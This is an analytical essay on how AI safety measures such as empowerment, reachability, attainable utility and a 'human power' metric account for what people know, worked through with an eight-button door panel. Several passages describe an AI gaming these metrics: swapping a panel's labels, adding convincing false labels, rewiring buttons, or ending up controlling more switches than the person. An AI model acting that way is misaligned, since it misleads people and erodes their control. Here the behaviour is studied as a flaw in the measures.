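Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) point out in *First Contact* that if we randomly reassign the keys of a QWERTY keyboard, each key still types exactly one character. Just as much information therefore passes from the user's commands to the next state, although the new layout is probably much less intuitive. To favour intuitive layouts, they added a second term, the information that passes from the state to the user's commands. They assumed that a confusing interface makes people's commands more erratic. That may well be true of someone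 hunting for the right key, but not of the misinformed person at the panel, who trusts the labels and consistently presses the wrong button.

Turner and colleagues' seemingly opposite complaint, that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding", can also be true. If designers count two moves as one action, an agent can get further in a fixed number of actions, and its empowerment may rise. Renaming the actions does not have this effect.

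One defence of the invariance is that people learn. Salge and Polani discuss a robot that responds to a person's movements. Their score does not depend on which response goes with which movement, provided the robot is consistent, because the person can then learn the connection and use it to direct the robot. On this view, capacity measures the control a person could have after enough practice, and a scrambled keyboard is better than a broken one. The defence is reasonable for a keyboard that someone will use for years, but it fails for a choice that comes only once, or if the AI rewires the panel every night. Each day's wiring is fixed while the person uses it, so the score is 3 bits every day, but what the person learned yesterday no longer helps.

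### A board of useless switches and a swapped interface

In November 2026 Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved two results that help distinguish ignoring a person's knowledge from ignoring their goals. In the first, a person stands in a hub with entrances to four rooms and a board of seven switches. The person wants to enter one of the rooms and has three steps to do it. A robot must either make the switches work and block the entrances, or open the entrances and freeze the switches.

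If the switches work, the person can flip any one of the seven or wait at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories over three steps, or 9 bits. If the entrances are open, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore blocks the entrances, and the person can't reach any of the rooms. If the robot had opened them, the person would have reached the room they wanted every time. Adding more switches or more steps widens the gap without limit.

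Reachability has the same fault if we compute it for the person instead of the AI. Counting the starting state, the person can reach 64 states within three steps when the switches work, but only five when the entrances are open. Attainable utility can avoid this fault, but only if someone has chosen the four rooms as its goals.

This result concerns goals. The person could know everything about the board and the rooms and still be unable to get through a blocked entrance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that such cases are common because human goals are coarse compared with the world. For example, we care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is. The result depends on the list of goals, though, because 9 bits of control over switches has some use for someone who likes arranging them.

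In the second result, a person uses an interface to pursue one of two equally likely goals. When the interface works properly, they attain their goal 90 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent of attempts end in a failure that looks the same for both goals. Somebody then swaps the connections, so that pursuing either goal produces what pursuing the other used to produce. The person carries on as before, and their success rate falls to zero.

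Ruiz-Serra and colleagues score both interfaces by goal revelation, which is how much an observer can learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. They connect this measure to empowerment through a chain of inequalities. Two equally likely goals carry 1 bit of uncertainty. The outcome reveals the goal 90 per cent of the time and reveals nothing otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. It is still 0.9 bits after the swap, because an observer who knows about the swap can read each outcome as a sign of the other goal. If the person has one action for each goal, capacity is also 0.9 bits in both cases.

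The swapped-interface result is the one that bears on knowledge. The person has lost no physical ability, and if they discovered the swap, they could deliberately pursue the opposite goal and again succeed 90 per cent of the time. They fail because they keep using a policy that suited the old connections. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold that policy fixed, include no beliefs and assume that everyone sees the full state, so their model can't be used to predict how long a real person would take to notice the swap.

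Adding the right goals to a measure would correct its bias toward the switches, but the swap would still not change its value. Attainable utility for each of the two goals is 0.9 both before and after the swap, because taking the maximum selects whichever action now works.

### Would it help to include brains in the state?

What someone knows is presumably a physical fact about their brain, so a detailed enough description of the physical state would include it. The 2005 paper already allows the outcome in empowerment to include the agent's memory. We might therefore expect a measure that compares physical states to account for knowledge automatically.

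Relative reachability would account for a person's knowledge in some cases if the state included it. Suppose the panel's state also records what the person believes about the wiring. If an AI permanently erased an informed person's knowledge, every state containing that knowledge would become unreachable, and relative reachability would penalise the AI.

The formula gives true and false beliefs the same weight, since each is another state. It also treats knowledge as recoverable if any policy would recover it. Suppose the manual is in a cupboard that the person has no reason to open. The best policy still opens the cupboard, so with γ = 1 the formula counts nothing as lost.

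Including the person's brain in the state doesn't change the result in the door example. If x is now the state in which every door is closed and the person has no idea how the buttons work, the formula still calculates the reachability of an open door 5 by taking the maximum over all eight buttons. The right button opens door 5 whatever the person believes, so the reachability is 1, the same as for someone who knows how the buttons work.

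The formula treats the action as a free choice made from outside the state. The state now includes the brain, but only as a record of beliefs that has no influence on which button the formula selects. If we instead let the brain determine the action, as it does in life, only one course of action would be possible in each state. The formula would then have no alternatives to maximize over, and it would become a prediction of what the person will do.

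## What must a person know for an option to be one they can choose?

Maisy is standing in front of a locked safe. The combination is 448-961-5237, but she does not know it. She is physically able to enter those ten digits, and the safe would open if she did. Can she open the safe?

### Success by luck and success by decision

According to Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, "can" has a weaker and a stronger sense, so both "yes" and "no" are right answers to whether Maisy can open the safe. She can open it in the weaker sense, "effectively", because something she is able to do would open it, but not in the stronger sense, "transparently", which roughly means that she cannot open it just by deciding to.

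The standard option measures use the weaker sense. If the safe can only end up open or closed, a single attempt at the dial gives Maisy 1 bit of empowerment, as much as a working light switch. But if she guesses the ten digits at random, her chance of opening the safe is one in ten billion.

We sometimes want the weaker sense, as when we say that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds without meaning that he can choose that exact time at will. In other cases we might want either sense. Suppose Charley can play the Moonlight Sonata but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. Charley can play the piece, but could not respond to a request for "Eddie's favourite".

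Schwarz argues that we need the stronger sense when we ask what someone ought to do. Suppose opening the safe would prevent a tragedy. We would not blame Maisy for leaving it closed, and it would be useless to advise her to open it but very useful to tell her the ten digits. The same reasoning applies to a measure of what people can decide for themselves. A person is not yet in a position to choose an option if nobody could sensibly advise them to take it without first telling them something more.

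Schwarz objects to defining the stronger sense by whether the person would succeed if they tried, as the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed in 1912, because a person can also succeed by luck. If 448-961-5237 happened to be the first number Maisy would try, she would succeed, but she still would not have the ability to open the safe. She would still lack it if a brain scanner told her, as soon as she formed the intention to dial the right number, that she was about to open the safe. She would then open it knowingly, but she would have hit on the number by chance.

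Schwarz therefore starts from a two-part definition. There must be an intention the person could form that would cause them to do the thing, and they must know that, if the thing is within their control at all, this intention would cause them to do it. The "if" is needed for cases like Dotty's. She is alone in a room with one unlocked door, which she wrongly believes is locked. She doesn't know that deciding to open the door would open it, but she does know that this is how she would open it if it could be opened, and most of us would say that she can leave. Unlike Maisy, Dotty knows how to take her option and is mistaken only about whether she has it.

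### Knowing that some action works and knowing which one

In *Doing without action types*, the logicians Duijf, Broersen and colleagues draw a similar distinction between causal ability and epistemic ability, which requires knowledge. In their example, someone is asked to pick the queen of diamonds from a face-down pack of cards. The person has the causal ability, because one of the 52 available actions would do it, but lacks the epistemic ability, because they do not know which action it is.

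Epistemic ability requires more than knowing that one has the causal ability. As Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ability and knowledge*, someone can know that they can guarantee a result and still not know how to guarantee it. The person with the cards knows that they have the causal ability, since they know that the queen is in the pack, but they don't know how to use it.

Horty and Pacuit illustrate the problem with a bet. One player places a coin on a table, and a second player bets on which side is up. In one version of the game the second player knows how the coin lies, and in the other version they do not. Either way, the second player knows that one of the two possible bets will win. What differs is the order of "every" and "some" in these two statements:

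- For every way the coin might lie, as far as the player knows, some bet wins.
- Some bet wins for every way the coin might lie, as far as the player knows.

The first statement is true in both versions. The second is true only if the player knows which side of the coin is up, because the player can then rule out the other position. Epistemic ability requires the second statement to be true.

The player must also be able to pick out and perform the winning action. "Bet on the side that is up" describes a winning bet, but a player who has not seen the coin cannot follow it. Horty and Pacuit deal with this by adding types of action, such as betting heads, to the logic. Duijf and colleagues get the same results without these types by asking whether the player could act in a way they would know brings about the win.

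AI researchers had run into this problem by 1969, when they tried to define "can" for a program that plans. They noticed that what a person can do depends on where we draw the line between the part of the person that chooses and the rest of the world. If we draw it at the joints, a person can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would achieve it. If we draw it at the nerves leading to the muscles, the person can no longer jump over buildings but can still ride a unicycle without having learned. We have to draw it further in, so that memory is among the fixed facts, before it follows that someone can't dial a secret telephone number they have never been told. Empowerment is calculated for an "empty shell", the agent with its controller removed, so the line is too far out to take account of what the person remembers.

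Robert Moore (1985) brought this kind of knowledge into planning in *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action*. Most planning programs assumed complete knowledge of the situation. Moore argued that an agent must check whether it has the information to carry out a plan, as well as whether the plan is physically possible.

*Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, a project report by Moore, Croft and colleagues (1985), explains the idea with a telephone call. A caller may know that reaching Smith requires dialling Smith's number, but not know whether the number is 221-1111, 221-1112 or some other number. The caller knows a correct description of the action without knowing which action it describes. Similarly, to follow a conditional plan such as "if the shop is open, go in, otherwise go home", a person has to know whether the shop is open.

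A person can still have an option when they lack the information it requires, if they can get that information. For example, a caller who doesn't know Smith's number can look it up in a directory. Moore also required the planner to work out how it could get the information it lacks. Whether a person has an option can therefore depend on how much time they have to find the information.

### Uniform strategies

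Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) turns these ideas into a test that a computer can run. It is a formal language for stating what an agent or group of agents can make happen whatever everyone else does. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2017) uses a version with two kinds of ability. The first allows the agent to make "lucky guesses" along the way, while the second requires that the agent can "identify and execute a strategy" that brings about the result.

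A strategy s is a policy, and s(q) is the action it prescribes in state q. For the first kind of ability, the strategy may assign a different action to every state, even if the agent cannot tell the states apart. For the second kind, the strategy must be uniform, meaning that it prescribes the same action wherever things look the same to the agent:

s(q) = s(q′) whenever q ∼ q′

Here q ∼ q′ means that the agent cannot distinguish state q from state q′.

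Suppose the uninformed person at the panel wants to open door 5. As far as they know, the panel could be wired in any of 40,320 ways. A strategy that allows lucky guesses can use the right button for each wiring, so it always succeeds. A uniform strategy must use the same button for every wiring, and any given button opens door 5 in only 5,040 of them.

A uniform strategy can still succeed without the agent knowing that it will. "Press button 3" is uniform, and it succeeds if button 3 happens to open door 5. The logic therefore distinguishes objective ability, which requires a uniform strategy that works from the actual state, from subjective ability, which requires one that works from every state the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one.

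The uninformed person can open all eight doors under the objective definition, because each door has a button that opens it, but none under the subjective definition. Jamroga and colleagues adopt the subjective definition and compare it to bridge or poker, where a player tries to find a strategy that wins whatever cards the opponents hold. This definition corresponds to epistemic ability, because an agent with such a strategy knows that it will work.

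Subjective ability doesn't require full knowledge of the state. Jamroga and colleagues describe a coercer who wants someone to vote for a particular candidate. After voting, the voter can either hand over proof of their vote or refuse. The coercer cannot tell how a voter who refuses has voted, so a uniform strategy must treat all refusers alike. The coercer can still guarantee that the voter either obeys or suffers, by punishing anyone who does not prove that they voted as instructed. But the coercer cannot punish refusers who disobeyed without also punishing refusers who obeyed.

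### How many doors can each person knowingly open?

A person's score is the number of doors for which they have subjective ability. The informed person knows the actual wiring, so they have a strategy for each door and score 8. The uninformed person scores 0.

The misinformed person is harder to score because these logics can represent ignorance but not false belief. They require the actual state to be among those the agent considers possible, but the misinformed person considers only the wiring shown on the labels possible, and the labels are wrong. If we tested their strategy only against that wiring, "press the button labelled 5" would pass and they would score 8, the same as the informed person. If we also require the strategy to work in the actual state, they score 0, which is correct because a false belief is not knowledge.

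These scores depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Schwarz discusses an old puzzle about a shuffled pack of cards lying face down. You can draw a card that is either red or black, but you cannot, in the stronger sense, draw a red card or a black one. Similarly, the uninformed person can guarantee that some door opens, but not any particular door. Someone who knows that the top four buttons open doors 1 to 4, but not which button opens which door, can guarantee that one of those four opens. If all four lead outside, that is all the person needs to know to get out.

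The test also counts a door only if one button opens it under every wiring the person considers possible. Suppose a person knows the original wiring but has heard that somebody may have swapped two of the wires, without hearing which. There are 28 possible swaps, so the person must allow for 29 wirings, including the original. For every door, the obvious button is wrong in at least one of these, so the person's score falls from 8 to 0. If all 29 are equally likely, pressing the obvious button would still open the door they want about 76 per cent of the time.

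Ordinary judgements about ability are more lenient. Schwarz thinks that someone can recite the first ten digits of π even if they give the correct digits only a 40 per cent chance, provided they give every other possibility a much lower one. In Boylan (2024), *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, Carol hits the dartboard on half of her attempts. Boylan finds it wrong to say that she knows how to hit the board and equally wrong to say that she doesn't. If there is no clear line in such cases, a measure that needs one must either draw it somewhat arbitrarily or use probabilities.

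### When the person can try again

So far the panel has allowed only one press. Suppose it now allows any number, and each door stays open just long enough for someone to walk through. A wrong press wastes a little time but does no other harm.

The person's memory now matters. Without memory, they see the same eight buttons and eight closed doors before every press, so a uniform strategy must prescribe the same button every time. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) defines uniform strategies for agents that remember. Such a strategy may depend on everything that has happened so far, as long as it prescribes the same action after any two histories the agent cannot tell apart.

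An uninformed person with a memory can press the buttons from left to right until the door they want opens. This works within eight presses for every possible wiring, so their score rises from 0 to 8. It takes 4.5 presses on average. If they are allowed only seven presses, they have a seven in eight chance of opening the door they want, but they can't guarantee opening any particular door, because the right button might be the eighth.

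The same strategy is available to the misinformed person, but they might instead keep trusting the other labels after the first wrong door opens. Which they would do depends on the person and cannot be inferred from the existence of a good strategy.

A measure that discounts slow routes could give partial credit for this sort of search. If we calculate reachability using only strategies the person could follow, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, each door scores 0.99 for the informed person and about 0.96, averaged over the possible wirings, for the uninformed one. Without discounting or a time limit, even Maisy counts as able to open the safe, because she could eventually try every combination, though at ten seconds each this could take her more than 3,000 years.

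A person can find the right option by trial and error only if a wrong attempt leaves that option available. Schwarz makes this point with a variation on Dotty's room. There are three doors, one unlocked, and Dotty believes that all three are locked. If she tries a locked door, an alarm rings and the unlocked door locks. She could therefore leave only by luck, whereas she could leave the room with one door by deciding to.

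Even one irreversible action can have this effect. Suppose that one of the panel's eight buttons cuts the power for good and each of the other seven opens a different door. If the person doesn't know which button cuts the power, they can't guarantee opening any door, because they might press that button first. If every arrangement is equally likely, they have an even chance of opening the door they want before they cut the power. But if someone tells them which button to avoid, they can guarantee opening any of the seven doors within seven presses, even though they still don't know which button opens which door.

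Prior knowledge matters most where actions are hard to undo, which are the same situations that led researchers to protect options. A person can learn how a new radio works by trying it, but they can't learn whether to have a kidney removed that way. When a choice is hard to undo, most of the difficulty is in finding the right action, and a measure that assumes the person will find it ignores that difficulty.

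### Does ignorance make a person less free?

Some theories measure freedom by counting options, whether or not anyone knows about them. In 1990, the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that three conditions imply a counting rule, under which one set of options offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more options. The first condition is that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom. The second is that two options offer more freedom than either of them alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change their ranking. The rule has no term for anyone's beliefs, so a hidden option counts as much as an obvious one.

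The philosophers Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), and Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), defend the idea that people can have more or less freedom overall. On their approach, a person is unfree to do something when other people prevent it. Ignorance that nobody caused is not prevention, so it does not make the person unfree, but the person may not be free either. Kramer ties being free to do something to being able to do it, so he has to say which sense of "able" matters for Maisy, who is able to open the safe in one sense but not in the other.

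There are good reasons to count options that a person doesn't know about. A prisoner who learns that the cell was never locked will say that they could have left at any time. It would also be odd if two people living under the same laws had different amounts of freedom because only one of them had read the laws. Carter argues that freedom is valuable partly because we do not know what we will come to want, which would give even undiscovered options some value. Ordinary use of "can" also offers some support. Schwarz notes that "Maisy wasn't able to open the safe, but she did open the safe" sounds wrong, and admits to becoming more inclined, after thinking about the sentence for longer, to accept that Maisy can open it.

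The unlocked cell example is persuasive, though, largely because the cell has one door and the prisoner would know how to try it. If the door instead had a keypad and nobody had told the prisoner the code, the claim that the prisoner could have left at any time would be much less convincing. The example therefore supports counting options that people are unaware of but would know how to take, and gives much less support to counting options like Maisy's.

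The two kinds of count also serve different purposes. A count of unprevented options is suited to judging a government or a jailer, because it measures what they have closed off. An AI that helps a person can change what the person knows as well as which options are open to them, so it needs to distinguish a lack of information from a lack of options. At the panel, the uninformed person has eight unprevented options but can knowingly take none of them, which suggests that they need an explanation. Someone whose panel has no power has no options of either kind and needs an electrician. An AI with only one of the counts could not tell these cases apart.

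### Four things a person might need

"Knowing about an option" can mean several things, and a measure could require any or all of them. The least demanding requirement is that the person is aware of the option. Dotty, in the room with one door, fails only this one. She would know what to do if she thought the door was worth trying, so telling her that it is unlocked would be enough.

Maisy is aware of the safe and would like to open it, but she doesn't know how. Knowing how to take an option is not enough if a person is physically unable to take it. Boylan discusses a pianist who remembers exactly how to play a concerto but can no longer play it because of an injured finger, and a ski instructor who can tell students precisely what to do but falls over when trying it. We can say that the instructor knows how to ski, but when we watch the falls, we can equally say that the instructor doesn't.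 Maisy would know how to open the safe if she were told ten digits, but the instructor needs practice, so an AI could not always give people know-how by giving them information.

A person might also know how to take an option without understanding its consequences. Suppose someone knows which button opens door 5 but not that opening it sets off the sprinklers. They can knowingly open the door but not knowingly set off the sprinklers, just as Charley can knowingly play the sonata but not knowingly play Eddie's favourite piece. ATL can express this by making the outcome more detailed, so that we check whether the person has a uniform strategy that both opens door 5 and leaves the room dry. But nobody foresees all the consequences of anything they do, so a measure that required complete understanding would leave everyone with no options. Someone has to decide which consequences matter, and that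 brings back part of the question about human values that option measures were meant to avoid.

Finally, the person must be able to choose the option for reasons. In Schwarz's example, someone with a severe fear of spiders may see a spider, know how to pick it up and understand that it is harmless, but still be unable to form the intention to do so, whatever the arguments in favour. Schwarz therefore does not count picking it up as an option, but leaves open how strong the fear has to be. A uniform strategy cannot represent this limit, because it may prescribe any physically available action, including picking up the spider. To account for the limit, a measure would need a model of what the person could bring themselves to do. More information would not give this person the option, though treatment for the phobia might.

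## Can beliefs and likely behaviour be built into the measure?

The standard measures use the true effects of each action and the best choice of action, and researchers have tried changing each. One approach calculates empowerment from the effects an agent believes its actions have. Another keeps the true effects but replaces the best choice with a prediction of what the person would do. At the eight-button panel, a score based on believed effects picks out the uninformed person but not the misinformed one. A score based on predicted actions can pick out both, provided the prediction accounts for each person's beliefs.

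### Empowerment as the agent sees it

Wilson and colleagues define objective empowerment as the channel capacity calculated from the true probabilities of what follows each action, and subjective empowerment as the channel capacity calculated from the agent's beliefs about those probabilities. The two values get closer as the beliefs become more accurate.

Wilson and colleagues write that ideally we would measure true empowerment, meaning what the agent can actually do, but they have no formula for it. One obstacle is false beliefs, and another is that channel capacity allows every way of choosing actions, including ways that the agent's goals would rule out. A footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball almost anywhere, but a player who wants to score has only one thing to do. If we counted only what the player would choose, empowerment would fall to 0 just when the player was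 best placed to score. Wilson and colleagues therefore keep the free choice of actions and change only the probabilities.

The example is a T-shaped maze in which a simulated agent can go left, right or down to a cue. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, and each arm is equally likely to hold the cheese. An arrow at the cue points towards the cheese. An agent that enters either arm can't leave, and keeps getting whatever it found there.

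At the start, left and right look the same to the agent, because each offers an even chance of cheese or a shock. Its three actions therefore have only two distinguishable results, so its subjective empowerment is 1 bit. Inside either arm it is 0, because nothing the agent does makes a difference. After visiting the cue, the agent expects cheese from one arm, a shock from the other and an arrow at the cue, so its subjective empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

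Visiting the cue does not move the cheese. Someone who could see over the walls and calculated empowerment from the cheese's actual position would get 1.585 bits both before and after the visit. The increase therefore comes entirely from what the agent has learned.

The maze tests uncertainty but not false beliefs, because Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs to the correct probabilities. The result also depends on what counts as an observation. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, so each action already has a different result and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent visits the cue. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only observations that the agent has preferences about, which would mean specifying some of its goals.

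*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) also calculates empowerment from beliefs, for an agent that does not know where food is. Each combination of location and belief gets its own score. Empowerment has no step-by-step formula like the one for reachability, so the calculation has to cover every possible action sequence and what the agent would expect to observe after each.

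At the panel, the informed person knows that each button opens a different door, so their subjective empowerment is 3 bits. The uninformed person thinks every button is equally likely to open any door, so they expect the same outcome probabilities whichever of the eight they press, which gives 0 bits. The misinformed person is wrong about which door each button opens but still believes that each opens a different one, so they also get 3 bits. Subjective empowerment therefore reflects ignorance but not error, and an AI could raise it by putting convincing labels on the uninformed person's panel, even if the labels were wrong.

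### Belief-based attainable utility uses the AI's beliefs

Attainable utility preservation also has a belief-based version, but the beliefs are the AI's. It comes from Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), a paper on designing AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. The assistant sees only part of the state, and the penalty is:

Penalty = (1/k) Σ |E[uᵢ(S) under b∅] − E[uᵢ(S) under b′]|

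Here u₁ to uₖ are auxiliary functions that give each state S a value between 0 and 1. b′ gives the probability of each state after the assistant acts, and b∅ gives the probabilities if it does nothing. Both start from the assistant's own belief state. The model includes a human with separate observations, but the penalty has no term for what that human knows.

Suppose an assistant knows the panel's wiring and swaps the labels. If the auxiliary functions depend only on doors and wires, their expected values don't change and the penalty is 0. A designer could add a function for whether the person knows which button to press, but would have to think of it in advance. The assistant's objective also includes a truthfulness term that penalises false statements, but an assistant that says nothing avoids this penalty, so it has no reason to explain the wiring to the uninformed person.

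### From the best action to the predicted one

Heitzig and Potham's human power metric still uses the AI's best estimate of what actions do, but no longer assumes that the person finds the best action. It needs a human model and a list of possible goals, each defined as a set of states. For each state s and goal g, the human model gives π(a | s, g), the probability that the person would take action a in s if they were pursuing g.

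The human power metric can let a person's brain determine their action and still have alternatives to compare, because it varies the person's goals. It holds their beliefs and habits fixed and predicts what they would do if they wanted door 1, then door 2, and so on. This also avoids the difficulty with the footballer, because the player's present wish to score is only one of the goals considered.

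The metric starts with C(s, g), the person's capability to attain goal g from state s. It is 1 if g already holds in s, and 0 if s is a final state in which g does not hold. Otherwise:

C(s, g) = γ × Σ π(a | s, g) Σ p(z | s, a) C(z, g)

The first sum is over the person's actions a and the second is over the next states z. The probabilities p(z | s, a) account for the likely actions of the robot and other people, and γ is the discount factor. If we replaced the average over π with "max over a", the formula would give the reachability of a set of states. With the average, C is the discounted probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it.

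Heitzig and Potham derive this form partly from six conditions:

- C depends only on the probabilities of the different courses that events could take.
- C is 0 exactly when the goal has no chance of coming about.
- C is 1 when the goal already holds and less than 1 otherwise.
- Before the goal is attained, C depends only on the probabilities of the values it could have at the next step.
- C rises continuously as those values rise.
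- If two situations have the same chance of leading to a particular next state, the value of that state does not affect which situation ranks higher.

Heitzig and Potham prove that any measure that meets their conditions must transform the next step's values, average them and transform the result. The conditions do not determine which transformations to use. Heitzig and Potham choose a plain average multiplied by γ, which they call a "pragmatic choice". None of the conditions refers to knowledge, and knowledge can affect the score only through the human model.

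### Adding up the goals

The person's power in state s combines their capabilities for all the goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. Seven further conditions lead to this formula. Four of them together give a sum with one term for each goal: the labels of the goals make no difference, the score rises continuously with each capability, a goal with the same capability in two situations does not affect which situation ranks higher, and adding an unattainable goal changes nothing.

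The exponent comes from two conditions about reliability and delay. The first is that power must rise when some capability shifts from a goal the person is less likely to attain to one they are already more likely to attain. The second is that reducing all capabilities by the same factor must not change which of two situations ranks higher. The logarithm comes from the last condition, that the scores of two independent parts of a person's life add up. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty then has log₂ k bits of power, the same as the empowerment of an agent with k certain outcomes.

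Heitzig and Potham recommend setting ζ to 2, mainly for symmetry. Suppose exactly one of k goals will come about. A person who can choose which one scores log₂ k bits. If chance decides and each goal is equally likely, the person scores (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They regard the second situation as the mirror image of the first, with all the power belonging to chance. Setting ζ to 2 makes the second score the negative of the first. This argument concerns the elegance of the scale and does not show how much people value reliability.

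For the panel, we take the eight open doors as the goals, set γ to 1, and assume the human model correctly predicts which button each person would press. The informed person has a capability of 1 for every door, so their power is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The uninformed person has a capability of 1/8 for every door. The eight squares add up to 1/8, so their power is log₂ (1/8), or −3 bits. The misinformed person has a capability of 0 for every door, so their power is log₂ 0, or minus infinity.

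These figures omit Heitzig and Potham's requirement that every state belong to some goal. We could meet it by adding a ninth goal, "all doors closed", which already holds at the start. The scores would then be about 3.17, 0.17 and 0 bits, in the same order as before.

The metric also handles partial knowledge better than a count of the doors someone can open with certainty. The person who had heard that two wires might have been swapped scored 0 on that count, but they have about a 76 per cent chance of opening the door they want, which gives them about 2.2 bits of power.

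However, the exponent can produce odd rankings among people who know nothing. An uninformed person who always presses the top left button always opens the same door. Their power is 0 bits, compared with −3 for someone who presses at random, yet each gets the door they want one time in eight. If an AI could not explain the panel to the person who presses at random, it could raise their score from −3 to 0 by rewiring every button to open the same door. If ζ were 1, which the reliability condition rules out, all of these cases would score 0.

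### Menus, confirmations and commitments

Because the human power metric allows for mistakes, adding options can lower it. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that decides how many choices, k, to offer a person. Each choice leads to a different goal. The person is Boltzmann-rational, which means that better actions are more likely but worse ones are still possible, and the parameter β (beta) sets how strongly the person favours the better ones. The chance of picking the right choice is:

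C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

With β at 2, the right choice is about 7.4 times as likely as any particular wrong one. Adding options to a menu makes more goals available but lowers the chance of picking the right option. Power is highest when the number of options, k, is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), and adding more beyond that reduces it.

| Choices offered | Chance of picking the right one | Human power (ζ = 2) | Empowerment |
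|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

Six choices are best in this case, and with more than 40 the person scores lower than someone who has no choice at all. The result depends heavily on β. Raising it to 5 increases the best number to about 147. The result also assumes that every extra choice makes a mistake more likely by the same rule, which fits a list of 100 names in random order better than an alphabetical one. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, which would give a robot a reason to sort the list as well as to shorten it.

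Mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants it to do either A or B, but gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, both when ordering and when confirming. If a confirmation doesn't match the order, they start again. Without confirmation, the robot does the right thing 90 per cent of the time. One confirmation raises this to 98.8 per cent and two raise it to 99.9 per cent. But each answer takes a step. With γ at 0.99, the capability is 0.891 without confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two, so the robot asks for one confirmation before obeying.

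The exact number depends on how the formula treats delay. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), did not discount the first round of answers, and in the same case the robot asked twice. Both calculations assume that the robot considers only the person's present power. If it also weighed their power at later steps, it would ask more often, because delaying an irreversible action keeps the person's choice open for longer. More mistakes do not always lead to more questions, because an error-prone person will often fail to confirm a correct order.

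The earlier version also has an example similar to the panel, in which a robot can do task A or task B and a person has two buttons. The robot can commit to a meaning for each button, keep its plan for the buttons secret, or do one of the tasks without waiting. The person's power is 1 bit if they know what the buttons mean and use them correctly, and 0 bits if the robot just does one task. If the buttons have secret meanings, the person can only guess, and their power is −1 bit when ζ is 2. The robot therefore commits to a meaning for each button if it can. Empowerment would be 1 bit with or without the commitment, as long as the two buttons led to different tasks.

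Heitzig and Potham generalise this by proving that a robot able to bind itself to any fixed policy at the start can do no better than commit to the policy it would have followed anyway. The robot's behaviour stays the same, but the person can now predict it. The person could still act exactly as before, so their chance of attaining each goal cannot fall, and it will usually rise. The proof assumes a single, perfectly rational person who has no goals about the commitment itself and believes that the robot may do anything it has not ruled out.

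A robot can rarely explain its whole policy, so they also consider a robot with a limited number of buttons. It would divide the possible goals into groups and label each button with the behaviour that best serves one group.

Another of their examples shows the limits of this incentive. A robot opens a series of boxes of switches that each control some part of the world. The person can read fewer than half of the labels, and the robot can read the rest but cannot talk. It hands over the switches whose labels the person can read, because those raise the person's power. It keeps the others, since handing them over would take time and give the person nothing they could use. The metric correctly leaves out options that the person cannot use, but the robot ends up controlling more switches than the person does.

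### What the human model assumes people know

Heitzig and Potham sketch a model in which a person follows a habit with some probability. Otherwise, the person estimates how well each action would serve their goal and chooses in the error-prone way described in the menu example. The estimate depends on what they expect other people to do, and that expectation may be false.

In the equations of the 2025 version, however, the person makes this estimate using the true transition probabilities. They may be wrong about other people or the robot, but they know how everything else works. This is enough for the two-button example, because the robot decides what the buttons do. At a panel with fixed wiring, the same model would predict that everyone tends to press the correct button, so the uninformed and misinformed people would score as high as an equally careful informed person.

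A supplement to that paper extends the equations to people who see only part of the state. Each person's action depends on their memory, the sequence of their observations so far. They therefore behave the same way in any two situations they cannot tell apart, as a uniform strategy requires. This covers the uninformed person, who has seen nothing that distinguishes one wiring from another.

The equations still mishandle misinformed people. As written, they average a person's chance of success over the states that the person's memory makes likely, including states other than the actual one. Labels on buttons are usually right, so someone looking at shuffled labels would still score nearly 3 bits.

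To give the misinformed person the low score they should have, a designer has to use two sets of beliefs. For a single press:

C(g) = Σ π(a | the person's beliefs, g) × p(g | a)

The first factor predicts the person's choice of button from their beliefs, and the second uses the AI's knowledge of the wiring to calculate whether that button works. If we used the person's beliefs for both factors, the three scores would be 3, −3 and 3 bits. The 2026 paper allows any human model in which behaviour depends on the state and the goal, so a designer can use this combination by including the person's beliefs in the state. The AI then needs to know what each person believes, and if it wrongly assumes that the misinformed person knows the wiring, it will score them at 3 bits.

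### How human power is related to empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single choice, human power is at least as high as empowerment if each outcome is a separate goal, ζ is 1 and the person always takes the best action. This can fail when the person makes mistakes. With ζ at 1, for instance, the uninformed person has 0 bits of power but 3 bits of empowerment.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures without assuming that the person acts well. They prove a chain of inequalities for a fixed period of interaction:

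B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

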